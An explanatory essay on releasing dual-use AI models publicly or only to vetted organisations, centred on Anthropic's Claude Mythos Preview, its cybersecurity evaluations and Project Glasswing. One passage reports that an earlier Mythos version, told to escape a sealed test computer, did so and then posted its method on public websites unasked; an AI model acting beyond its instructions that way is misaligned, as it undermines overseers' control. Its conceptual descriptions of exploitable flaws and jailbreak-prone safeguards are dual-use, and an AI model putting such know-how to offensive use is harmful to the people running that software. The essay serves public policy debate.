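# Should Capable Dual-Use AI Models Be Released to the Public or Only to Selected Organisations?

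## What does it mean to release a dual-use AI model, and to whom?

A dual-use AI model is one whose abilities can be used both to protect and to harm. The most debated are general-purpose language models that became good enough at programming to find flaws in software and write code that exploits them. A bank's security team can use that ability to repair the bank's systems, while a criminal can use it to break in. The same problem arises in biology, where knowing which mutations let a virus escape immunity helps both vaccine designers and anyone trying to design a weapon.

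Between 2020 and early 2026, developers usually tested a model, added protections and then offered it to everyone, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*. In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic instead gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, only to organisations it had chosen. It was the first time since 2019 that a major developer had withheld a model from the public as too dangerous, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*. Since Anthropic's decision, people have disagreed about whether such models should go to the public or only to selected organisations.

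### From a flaw to an attack

Suppose a company sells appointment software to clinics. A patient logs in to read a letter whose web address ends in 1041. She mistypes the last digit and sees another patient's letter. The software checks that she has logged in, but the programmers forgot to make it check that the letter is hers. This is a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone make software do what its owner does not allow. It is a zero-day until the people who could fix it learn about it.

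An exploit is working code, or a procedure, that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Here it would be a script of a few lines that logs in once, counts upwards from 1 and saves every letter it receives. In most real systems, turning a vulnerability into an exploit is much harder, because the attacker has to get round other defences and may have to combine several flaws. The work involved has protected many systems with known flaws. Peter Swire, a professor of cybersecurity at Georgia Tech, told Scientific American that one risk after Mythos is that this work becomes easier.

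The company fixes the vulnerability by releasing a patch, a change to the software. One added line that checks whether the letter belongs to the logged-in patient would be enough. But the patch protects a clinic only once that clinic has installed it, and its release leaves clinics that wait worse off in one respect, because anyone can compare the old and new versions and work out the flaw from the line that changed.

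The attacker and the defender need the same skill for nearly all of this. Both have to read the code and notice the missing check. The defender will often write the exploit too, to prove that the flaw is real and that the patch stops it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in a newsletter quoted by The Decoder that an AI good at finding vulnerabilities for defence "can easily be repurposed for offensive purposes". The two users differ in permission and intent, and neither shows in the code. A request to test the clinic software reads the same whether it comes from the company or from someone who has stolen a copy.

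### The steps of release

AI releases are often described as either open or closed, which *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) calls a false dichotomy. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) arranged the options largely by technical means, from systems that only the developer can access, through hosted websites and programming interfaces, to files that anyone may download. Debate about dual-use models has focused more on who the users are, so the table sorts the options by user.

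| Step | Who can use the model | What the developer can monitor | Can it withdraw access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's own staff and automated systems | Whatever it chooses to log | Yes |
| Government testers | A public body that measures the model's abilities | Whatever the testing agreement allows | Yes, if the developer hosts the model |
| Selected partners (restricted release) | Organisations the developer has picked | Requests and answers, within the contract | Yes, if the developer hosts the model |
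| Verified users (verified access) | Anyone who passes set checks of identity and purpose | Requests and answers, tied to a checked identity | Yes, user by user |
| General availability | Any customer, through an app or a programming interface | Requests and answers, tied to an account | Yes, though a banned user may open a new account |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the files | Nothing, once the files are on someone else's machine | No |

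A developer may skip steps or stop at any of them. The largest difference is between open weights and the steps before it. At those earlier steps, the model normally runs on servers the developer controls, so users send requests and get answers without having a copy of the model. Shevlane, a researcher on AI governance, named this arrangement structured access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises its purpose as letting the developer enforce rules of use, monitor use, and revoke access.

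A developer gives up control over a model's safeguards and who can use it when it publishes the weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models and warned in their model card that determined attackers could train them further to get past their refusals, and that the company could not then add protections or revoke access. The remaining obstacle is hardware. Solaiman points out that ordinary consumer machines are unlikely to run the largest models, though companies and public projects have been making the necessary computing power easier to get.

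Developers have only partial control over who uses a model, even when they host it. Solaiman notes that a developer cannot fully monitor whether users share a screen or password, or whether a partner who holds the files sends them to somebody else. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only as a hosted service, planning to publish the weights later, but the weights leaked 12 days after the launch. Partners may also have good reason to resist monitoring. A bank that scans its own code with a model produces a list of its unrepaired flaws, and it will not want an outside company to keep a copy.

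Selected partners and verified users have both passed some kind of check, but developers choose their partners, while users apply for verified access. A small security firm that the developer has never heard of has no way to become a partner, but it can apply for verified access and try to meet the criteria. In April 2026, Anthropic announced both a list of partners for Mythos Preview and a future programme to which security professionals could apply.

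Government testers are unusual among recipients because they use the model to evaluate it, not to secure their own systems. Others benefit from their access mainly by getting a second opinion on the model. The UK's AI Security Institute, a state body that evaluates advanced models, tested Mythos Preview early and published what the model could do and how the test conditions were easier than real life.

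Withholding a model from the public addresses misuse by outsiders, but does much less about a model that misbehaves while its own developer is testing it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found that governance of internal use was apparently absent. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes developers using highly capable models for AI research itself with limited outside oversight. In November 2026, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, according to an Axios report summarised in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The Axios report also linked unreleased models to that year's hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI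 models for others, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*.

### Who may use it, and what it will do for them

Each step in the table describes who can use a model. Developers separately limit what the model will do for those users through safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop it from helping with harmful tasks. Training can teach a model to refuse. A classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, can block the ones it classes as dangerous. Users look for ways around both, and a method that works is called a jailbreak.

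In the clinic software example, an AI developer could offer three versions of a model, all running on the same weights. The public version could explain what a missing ownership check is and help a programmer add one, but not write the script that collects everyone's letters. The version for a verified security researcher could have safeguards relaxed enough to write a script that fetches a single test letter as proof of the flaw. The software's maker might get a version that attempts a complete attack on a copy of the system.

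Even with only three safeguard settings (full, relaxed for security work, and off), the five hosted steps give fifteen possible policies. Open weights add only one more, because a user who holds the weights can train the safeguards away. "The public or large organisations only" covers two of the six steps and does not specify a safeguard setting. Two people can therefore argue over it without disagreeing about any actual policy, because one is picturing a public model that will attack anything on request and the other a public model that refuses. Some proposals do not fit the phrase at all. Business Today reports that one idea under discussion in November 2026 was to keep the full abilities of advanced systems from the public and let people reach them only through products built for business, science or mathematics. This would limit the tasks as much as the users.

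The choice of users still matters. If safeguards often fail, a public version with blocked abilities is little different from one without the blocks, and the developer must again decide who gets access.

### GPT-2, 2019

OpenAI faced an early form of the problem with GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any text a user gave it. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters (weights) and had learned to predict the next word by training on 8 million web pages. When OpenAI announced the model in *Better language models and their implications* (14 February 2019), it released a technical paper and a much smaller version, but withheld the full model, its dataset and the training code. It feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate abuse, spam and phishing (messages that trick people into revealing information such as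 passwords).

Later accounts, including Mint's *How dangerous is Mythos, Anthropic’s new AI model?*, say OpenAI declared the model too dangerous to release. The announcement does not use that phrase and is much more hesitant. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the work. It hoped to gain time for discussion.

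The experiment became a staged release. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) lists the versions OpenAI published: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August, and the full 1.5 billion in November. Meanwhile, four research institutions studied the larger versions under agreements with OpenAI. Selected researchers therefore had a stronger model than the public did, so OpenAI was varying both who had access and what they had access to. If serious abuse had appeared in June, OpenAI could have withheld the 774-million-parameter version, but it could not have recalled the smaller ones because they had been published as downloadable files.

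By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a similar model with 8.3 billion parameters. These models reduced the marginal risk of releasing the full GPT-2, meaning the harm it would add beyond what people could already do with available tools. A survey by researchers at Cornell University also suggested that this risk was limited, since readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version already public. When OpenAI published the full model in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

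That finding is limited because Solaiman and colleagues had monitored public forums, where they saw talk of misuse but no working tools. They acknowledged that states and sophisticated criminal groups were harder to observe. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute, one of the four partners, had shown that further training could make GPT-2 produce propaganda for four different ideologies. Nine months without a visible incident could mean that the danger was always small or that the delay helped a little, and there isn't enough evidence to tell which.

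People disagreed from the start about whether GPT-2's staged release was a smart precaution or a publicity stunt, as MIT Technology Review reported in *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). The uneventful outcome supported those who had called it a stunt. When Anthropic began selling a Mythos model to the public with added safeguards in June 2026, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus noted in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that several people who wrote the GPT-2 announcement had later joined Anthropic. He accused them of repeating the same routine for seven years: "scare, hype, release". In *Anthropic's new Mythos model*, the journalist Mathew Ingram compared the suspicion to the fable of the boy who cried wolf, with the difference that Anthropic also has shares to sell.

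Suspicion about motives is reasonable, since a frightening model attracts customers and investors, but it is a weak argument about the models themselves. OpenAI in 2019 was guessing at what people might do with fluent text, whereas Anthropic in 2026 could point to flaws in particular programs, which other engineers could check. Selling a model to the public with added safeguards does not show that the company had changed its mind about the version without them.

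### The questions in dispute

One disagreement is about who needs access. Most people never look for flaws in software, and it is unclear how much they lose if only organisations such as software makers and banks can ask a model to write an exploit. The restriction would matter more to volunteers who maintain widely used programs and independent researchers who test other people's software.

Another question is who gains most from wide access. A restricted release gives the chosen defenders time with a model before attackers have an equally capable one. Other defenders don't get that time, though they may benefit from patches the chosen ones produce. General availability gives all defenders access to the model, but attackers get it on the same day.

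Few people want to withhold every model or to publish every model regardless of what it can do, so somebody has to decide where to draw the line. That means setting a capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous ability at which a developer or a government requires extra precautions, and specifying what evidence would show that a model has crossed it.

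## Why was Claude Mythos Preview given only to selected organisations?

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. On 7 April, the company announced that it would not offer the model to the public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the report of test results that accompanies a new model, attributes this decision largely to the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. The Anthropic researchers who tested that skill wrote that nobody had trained the model specifically for it, and that it came with general improvements in programming, reasoning and working without supervision (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*).

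Other dangers mattered less to the decision. Anthropic judged, with substantial uncertainty, that the risk of a catastrophe from new chemical or biological weapons would stay low even if everyone could use the model. It also reported that when a tester told an earlier version to break out of a sealed test computer and message a researcher, the model did so, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. Anthropic considered the risks from such behaviour manageable and warned users not to leave the model unmonitored where it could do serious harm. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its written rules for handling dangerous models, did not require the restriction.

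### Old flaws in well-tested software

Carlini and colleagues searched for flaws in much the same way each time. They put a program and its source code in a sealed-off container with no internet connection and gave Mythos Preview a prompt that amounted to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program." The model first rated each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. Separate copies then examined different files, starting with the top-rated ones. Each copy read the code, guessed where it might fail, and ran the program to check. If it found a flaw, it wrote a report with a demonstration. A final copy filtered out the trivial reports.

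The oldest flaw they found was 27 years old and was in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. When one computer sends data to another, the receiver reports which stretches have arrived and the sender keeps a list of the gaps. OpenBSD checked that the end of a reported stretch was plausible but did not check the start. An attacker could therefore give a start about two billion positions away from the real data, which would make OpenBSD's arithmetic overflow. The stretch would then appear to begin both before the gap and after everything already received, which is impossible. OpenBSD would delete the only gap on its list, try to attach a new one to the deleted entry, and crash.

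Carlini and colleagues found this flaw in about a thousand runs, which cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The successful run cost under $50, but they point out that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

The flaw in FFmpeg, a library that many services use to read and write video, was 16 years old. Anthropic's 7 April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), noted that automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem. FFmpeg divides each video frame into slices and keeps a table of which slice each block of the picture belongs to. The number 65,535 in that table marks a block not yet assigned to a slice. Ordinary videos have a handful of slices per frame, but an attacker can build a frame with 65,536, so that one slice is numbered 65,535. FFmpeg then treats an empty position as part of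 that slice and writes outside the memory it should be using.

Finding these two flaws was impressive, but they are of limited use to attackers. The OpenBSD flaw lets an attacker crash a machine but not control it, and Carlini and colleagues thought the FFmpeg flaw would be hard to turn into a working exploit. A 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, was much more serious because it let a stranger on the internet take complete control of a server running FreeBSD's file-sharing service. Mythos Preview found the flaw and wrote the exploit with no human help after the first request. An outside company had already shown that Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best public model at the time, could exploit the same flaw, but only with a person guiding it.

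Anthropic said it had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Outsiders could check very few of these in April, because software owners had fixed fewer than 1% of them and Anthropic would not publish details of the rest. Anthropic estimated the total from a sample. Human experts reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity ratings in 89% of cases. For some of the undisclosed findings, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes, which would let it prove later that it already had the documents describing them. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that a hash can't show whether a document is any good.

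### From finding flaws to exploiting them

In May, Anthropic researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Mythos Preview's ability to build exploits was one of the main reasons for its limited release. They were most concerned that the model could turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and then combine those into a complete attack. Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6 in three tests.

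| Test | What the model had to do | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 147 | Turn known crashes in the browser's JavaScript engine into working exploits | 2 successes in several hundred attempts | 181 successes |
| OSS-Fuzz | Find the worst crash it could at about 7,000 entry points in open-source programs, graded from 1 to 5 | One crash at grade 3, none higher | Ten at grade 5, which means full control of the program's execution |
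| CyberGym | Reproduce 1,507 known vulnerabilities from short descriptions | 0.67 | 0.83 |

In the most striking result, on Firefox, the model succeeded in 181 of 250 trials, or about 72%. Anthropic ran five trials from each of 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had discovered. To succeed, the model had to run its own code and copy a secret file. But it attacked only the JavaScript engine in a test setup, without the sandbox and other defences that surround the engine in the real browser. Nearly every success relied on the same two flaws, which Mozilla, Firefox's maker, had since fixed.

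Anthropic therefore repeated the test without those two flaws. *Firefox 147*, by hugobowne, lists the values from Anthropic's chart. Mythos Preview achieved full code execution in only 4.4% of trials but made at least partial progress, such as a controlled crash, in 85.2%. Opus 4.6 made any progress in 7.6% and almost never got further than partial control. So the 72% mostly measures how reliably Mythos Preview picks out the two best flaws from a set and exploits them. That is still worrying, because a real attacker needs only one or two good flaws.

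CyberGym shows a smaller gap, which may be even narrower than Anthropic first reported. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses a later figure of 74% for Opus 4.6, which cuts the gap from 16 percentage points to 9. Epoch AI also suspects that the best models have nearly reached the highest score the test allows.

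Two further findings suggest what public access might have changed. According to Carlini and colleagues, Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview overnight to find a way to take over a system remotely, and had a complete exploit by morning. This is an anecdote without a success rate. Carlini and colleagues also gave the model a list of 100 known flaws in Linux, the software that runs most of the world's servers. It picked 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of those. One took less than a day and cost under $2,000. These flaws already had patches, so the result mainly matters for people who are slow to install them.

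The model found flaws in Linux that an attacker could trigger from another machine, but after several thousand scans it had not managed to exploit any of them, because Linux has several layers of defence. Its only successful Linux exploits gave full control to an attacker who already had an ordinary account on the machine, usually by combining two to four flaws.

### An independent test on a simulated network

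Anthropic ran all the tests above and designed most of them (outside researchers created CyberGym), so independent results carry extra weight. The most detailed come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tested the model on multi-step attacks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to carry it out. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

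The simulated company had no security team or defensive software, and the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off an alarm. On a defended network, a security team that noticed the attacker at step 5 might cut off its access and prevent the remaining 27 steps. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself once it had network access, but couldn't say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

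The April version also failed to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which represents an industrial control system. AISI warned against drawing strong conclusions from this failure, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network and its ability to handle the industrial part was never tested.

That limit lasted about a month. In May, AISI tested a newer checkpoint, a version saved later in the model's development. It completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Ten attempts are too few to say confidently that 6 is better than 3, but no model had completed Cooling Tower before. AISI was already building harder simulations with active defences, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

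### Project Glasswing

Anthropic called its restricted release Project Glasswing. Its eleven launch partners included five makers of chips, devices or network equipment (Nvidia, Broadcom, Apple, Cisco and the security company Palo Alto Networks) and three big cloud providers (Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services). The other three were the security company CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase and the non-profit Linux Foundation. Most of them make software or equipment that many other organisations use. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and let them scan open-source programs as well as their own.

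The partners could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic expected them to look for flaws in their own code, test finished programs without seeing the source, protect individual devices, and run penetration tests (authorised attacks on their own systems). It promised up to $100 million in usage credits, or about $2 million each if some 50 organisations shared them equally. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (pieces of words) and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source security: $2.5 million to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF through the Linux Foundation, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation.

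Partners got a model with fewer restrictions than a public version would have had. Anthropic monitored their use with classifiers for three kinds of work: clearly prohibited work, such as making computer worms; high-risk work with some legitimate uses, such as developing exploits; and common security work, such as finding flaws. It let all of these requests through so that defenders could do their jobs. Anthropic planned to block the prohibited work, and in many or most cases exploit development, in a public model with strong hacking skills.

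On 2 June, Anthropic announced that it would add about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the new group covered industries with little representation in the first, including power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Each organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model. The company chose organisations where a successful attack could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This criterion is based on how many people depend on an organisation's software, so a small non-profit could qualify when a large retailer might not.

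### A head start for defenders

Anthropic said publicly that it limited access to give the defenders of important infrastructure a "head start". Carlini and colleagues explain the reasoning by comparing AI models to fuzzers, tools that feed a program huge amounts of random input to make it crash. When programmers first used fuzzers, people feared that attackers would use them to find flaws faster. Attackers did, but fuzzers also became a standard part of defence and now help protect a lot of open-source software. Carlini and colleagues expect AI models to follow the same path, with defenders eventually using them to fix flaws before releasing new code.

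They were less optimistic about the period before that, when attackers could gain more if developers released such models carelessly. They wanted the people who maintain the most important systems to start repairing them before similar models became widely available. The argument depends on other developers taking a while to catch up, but in June Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without adequate safeguards.

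Anthropic intended to restrict models of this class only temporarily. In April, it wrote that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but that it eventually wanted users to be able to deploy models of the same class safely and at scale. It planned to test new safeguards first on a less dangerous Opus model. By June, it thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced security tools, far more than the roughly 200 members of Glasswing. It had also promised in April to create a programme for security professionals. On 6 October, it announced that Glasswing members would move into one tier of an expanded version of that programme.

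### Was it marketing, or a shortage of computing power?

Critics who call the restriction marketing may mean that Anthropic exaggerated the model's abilities, or that it withheld a capable model for publicity. Test results can settle much of the argument about exaggeration, but they are little evidence of Anthropic's motives.

Epoch AI examined the charge of exaggeration by combining about fifteen cybersecurity tests, mostly of exploit building, into one index. Mythos Preview scored about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about 3 months ahead. Some sceptics had argued that the two models were equally good and that GPT-5.5 had reached the public without a disaster. Epoch AI found them partly right, because some of the tests they relied on used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5. Glasswing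 partners received a much stronger version. Other comparisons used tests on which both models scored near the maximum, so any difference was hard to see.

Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities made public in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Glasswing had also paid for an enormous amount of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, had already used several AI tools on their code. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. The startup AISLE also claims that small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. Epoch AI thinks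 Mythos Preview's advantage in this work may be that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious.

The sceptics therefore have a point about how Anthropic presented the model. The announcement emphasised thousands of newly found flaws, a kind of result that earlier models might have matched with enough money. The evidence of an improvement over earlier models is much stronger for exploit building, which Cheng and colleagues named as a main reason for the restriction.

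Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* is sympathetic to cynics about Anthropic's motives, noting that the company released a public version with guardrails only two months after calling Mythos Preview too dangerous. Anthropic also had an obvious interest in the attention, and its partners were potential customers who would pay once their credits ran out. thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, argues instead that giving the model to anyone with a credit card would have given attackers zero-days for almost all software. That may be an overstatement, since the model failed to exploit Linux remotely and AISI doubted its ability to attack defended networks, but a smaller danger would still have justified some delay.

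Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quotes a draft blog post, leaked by mistake before the launch, in which Anthropic warned of models that would "far outpace the efforts of defenders". The company had evidently settled on this explanation before it saw the public reaction. It wrote the draft for publication, however, so the leak doesn't show what its managers said in private. Publicity may well have made the decision more attractive, but the decision can be explained without it, since the danger Anthropic described was real enough for AISI to measure part of it.

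The evidence that computing costs limited the release is weaker. Smith's *Anthropic's Next Flagship Claude Mythos Delayed by Compute Intensity, 'Spud' Expected First* reports that, according to a leaked document, Anthropic thought the model too expensive to run at scale and needed to make it "much more efficient" before a general release. The outlet labels the article as AI-generated, so it deserves little weight without a better source. The claim is still plausible, because at Glasswing prices one AISI attempt that used its full budget of 100 million tokens would cost between $2,500 and $12,500 before discounts, depending on how much the model read and wrote.

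If Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve the public, withholding the model would have cost it little revenue, and caution would have been easier to choose. But a shortage wouldn't explain why customers had to work only on cybersecurity, since Anthropic could have raised its prices or limited how much each customer used. In June, Anthropic released one new model in two forms: Fable 5, for everyone, with safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos 5, for a small number of trusted partners, with the relevant safeguards lifted. Since both use the same underlying model, they should cost about the same to run, so a shortage of computing power can't explain why only Fable 5 went to the public.

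## Do ordinary users need a model that can find and exploit software flaws?

Ordinary users depend on software that other people wrote for their phones, laptops and home routers. If an AI model found a flaw in a user's phone, she could report it to the manufacturer, but she would then have to wait for an update. A software company that found the same flaw in its own product could repair it for all its customers. The case for giving such models to large organisations and not to the public starts from this difference in who can fix a flaw.

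### The argument for large organisations

Many people depend on the code and networks that large organisations run. Anthropic wrote when it launched Project Glasswing that its partners' systems represent "a very large portion of the world's shared cyberattack surface", meaning the places where an attacker could try to get in. When a browser company fixes a flaw, it protects millions of people who never hear about it. Mint was wary of Anthropic's commercial interest but called the approach sensible, because companies with a head start can test unpublished code and fix it before release.

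Large organisations also employ people who can act on the flaws a model finds. By June the Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and Anthropic wrote that the bottleneck was now verifying, disclosing and patching them. Someone has to reproduce each flaw, write a fix and check that it breaks nothing else. Jaya Baloo, chief operating officer of the security company Aisle, opposes restricted access but grants, in Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?*, that large companies and well-funded agencies have personnel and resources to fall back on.

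A developer can identify an organisation and hold it to a contract. *Anthropic says new Claude Mythos AI is too risky for public use* (Global News, 2026) quotes Anthropic's description of partners working "under terms that restrict its uses to cybersecurity". A bank that broke those terms could lose its access, be sued and damage its reputation, whereas an anonymous customer with a prepaid card might lose only an account that he can replace in minutes.

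On this view, the public would gain little from access and add some risk. Nobody has said quite so bluntly that the public would gain little, but the experts in Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) come close. Phil Venables, a former head of security at Google Cloud, told Axios that a company without Mythos could run an ordinary GPT, Claude or Gemini model on its code and still find "a ton of vulnerabilities". If a company with code to protect can manage without the strongest model, so can a person who has no code to protect.

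Usage figures offer weak evidence that few ordinary users need this ability. When Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June, its safeguards covered cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities. They triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, even though Anthropic had set them to catch some harmless requests. But the share of users affected may differ from the share of sessions, and users who knew the model would block a request had little reason to make it.

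When Help Net Security asked Baloo for the strongest case against her own view, she said that a capable model packs years of expertise into something anyone can use, so more people can carry out a sophisticated attack. Elite state hackers are not the main worry in this argument because they already have advanced abilities. Florian Tramèr, a professor of cybersecurity at ETH Zurich, similarly says in The Week's *AI arms race* that a lone hacker can try thousands of variants of an attack and move on whenever one fails.

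### What each grant of access costs

A calculation with invented numbers shows how strong this argument can be. Suppose that 1 in every 10,000 public users of an unrestricted model causes $10 million of harm with it, and the others cause none. The average harm is then $1,000 per user. If vetting applicants reduces the rate to 1 in a million, the average falls to $10. Vetting would be worthwhile as long as it cost less than $990 per approved user, including the losses from turning honest people away.

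The general formula is:

*average cost of a grant = chance of misuse × harm per misuse × share of that harm that would not have happened anyway*

The result changes in proportion to each of these three guesses. If only 1 in a million public users would misuse the model, vetting would prevent almost no misuse. The harm could also be very uneven. Out of 1,000 people who misuse the model, 999 might achieve nothing while one causes $10 billion of damage. The average would still be $10 million, but the developer might see no harm for a long time before the disaster and wrongly conclude that the model was safe.

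The hundredfold benefit of vetting is also uncertain, since checking an organisation's identity does little about a stolen password or a careless contractor. The Week reports that Anthropic was investigating how a group of users had got into Mythos Preview through an outside vendor's systems. If leaks like this added one harmful user for every 100,000 vetted grants, the average cost per grant would rise from $10 to $110, still well below the $1,000 without vetting. But a large organisation may let hundreds of employees use the model, and each of them counts as a grant.

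The last part of the formula is the marginal risk. If attackers have other tools, some of the harm will happen whatever the developer decides:

| Share of the harm that would happen anyway | Cost per public grant | Cost per vetted grant | Saving from vetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000 | $10 | $990 |
| 90% | $100 | $1 | $99 |
| 99% | $10 | $0.10 | $9.90 |

In the bottom row, a check that costs $50 does more harm than good.

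The real figure has probably moved down this table since April. In Fortune (2026), one commentator predicted that an open-source equivalent of Mythos would appear within a year or two. Lambert (2026) says in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, has reached that level. If he is right, it took about six months at most. Lambert had argued in early autumn that an open-weight Mythos in April would have been more or less fine. In the later post, written after a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in October, he said that he largely stood by this view but was nervous about it.

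Saxe (2026) adds in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that attackers who can alter an open model are unlikely to rely on a hosted one, where the developer can watch and block them. If so, vetting mostly keeps out less competent attackers.

The availability of other tools reduces both the benefit and the harm of access to Mythos. A researcher who can run GLM-5.3 on a rented server loses less if Anthropic denies her access. The spread of open models therefore weakens both the case for restricting Mythos and the complaints of people who cannot get it.

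The calculation so far leaves out the benefits users bring to others. Suppose that 1 public user in 10,000 finds and reports a flaw that would have cost other people $10 million. The average benefit is then $1,000 per user, and public access breaks even. Whether ordinary users "need" the model matters less than how many of them would report such flaws and whether a developer could identify those users in advance.

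### Independent researchers

Software companies already depend on outsiders to find vulnerabilities, and many pay for their reports through bug bounties. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges* reports that Microsoft, one of Glasswing's launch partners, paid more than $20 million to 562 researchers in 64 countries between July 2025 and June 2026. The researchers submitted 2,531 eligible reports. The program grew partly because of AI-assisted reports and partly because more software became eligible. The wider eligibility brought in over 300 extra reports, according to ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program*.

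Even with its resources, Microsoft evidently does not find all the flaws in its own software, and neither do other software makers. The Zero Day Initiative, which acquires vulnerabilities from their finders and passes them to the software's makers, had 719 advisories awaiting publication in August 2026. The finders credited in its *Upcoming Advisories* include people listed under their own names with no employer.

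These figures are a good argument against releasing the model only to large organisations, but a weaker one for releasing it to everyone. A developer could check 562 people one by one, though the list keeps changing. Microsoft (2025) paid 344 researchers in the previous year, so at least 218 of the 562 had not received a bounty from the company that year. A developer that admitted only people with a record of paid reports would have missed them.

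Newcomers were already reporting software flaws in large numbers before Anthropic announced Mythos. According to Cyber Daily's *AI revolution?* (2026), vulnerability reports across GitHub, a website where programmers share code, quadrupled between January and March 2026 compared with the previous 90 days, and the number of people submitting them more than doubled. Public models were apparently good enough for this work. It is less clear how much the newcomers helped, because every report takes time to review, and Baloo says that AI-generated reports have overwhelmed open-source maintainers.

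Willison, an independent developer who took the danger seriously, still called Anthropic's April decision "bad news for those of us who are not trusted partners" on his weblog. A week after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for security work, to the highest tiers of a programme with thousands of verified individuals. It objected on principle to Anthropic's approach, writing that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", according to The Standard. Both companies restricted access, since OpenAI still checked who those individuals were, but they disagreed about how many defenders to admit.

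### Volunteer maintainers

Large organisations maintain only some of the software that others depend on. Companies also build open-source software, which anyone may use and change, into their products, and a few people may do most of the maintenance. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer program curl, had made 20,000 of the 37,604 recorded changes to its code (53%) by January 2026, according to his article *My first 20,000 curl commits* (Stenberg, 2026). He worked on curl as a hobby for its first 23 years. One project cannot show how common this is, but an attack on curl's code could reach many large organisations.

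Anthropic recognised this problem from the start and let maintainers apply for access. Jim Zemlin, head of the Linux Foundation, wrote that maintainers should get the tools for free. In *Introducing Project Glasswing*, Zemlin (2026) warned against leaving the best security tools to "the few with the cash and the headcount".

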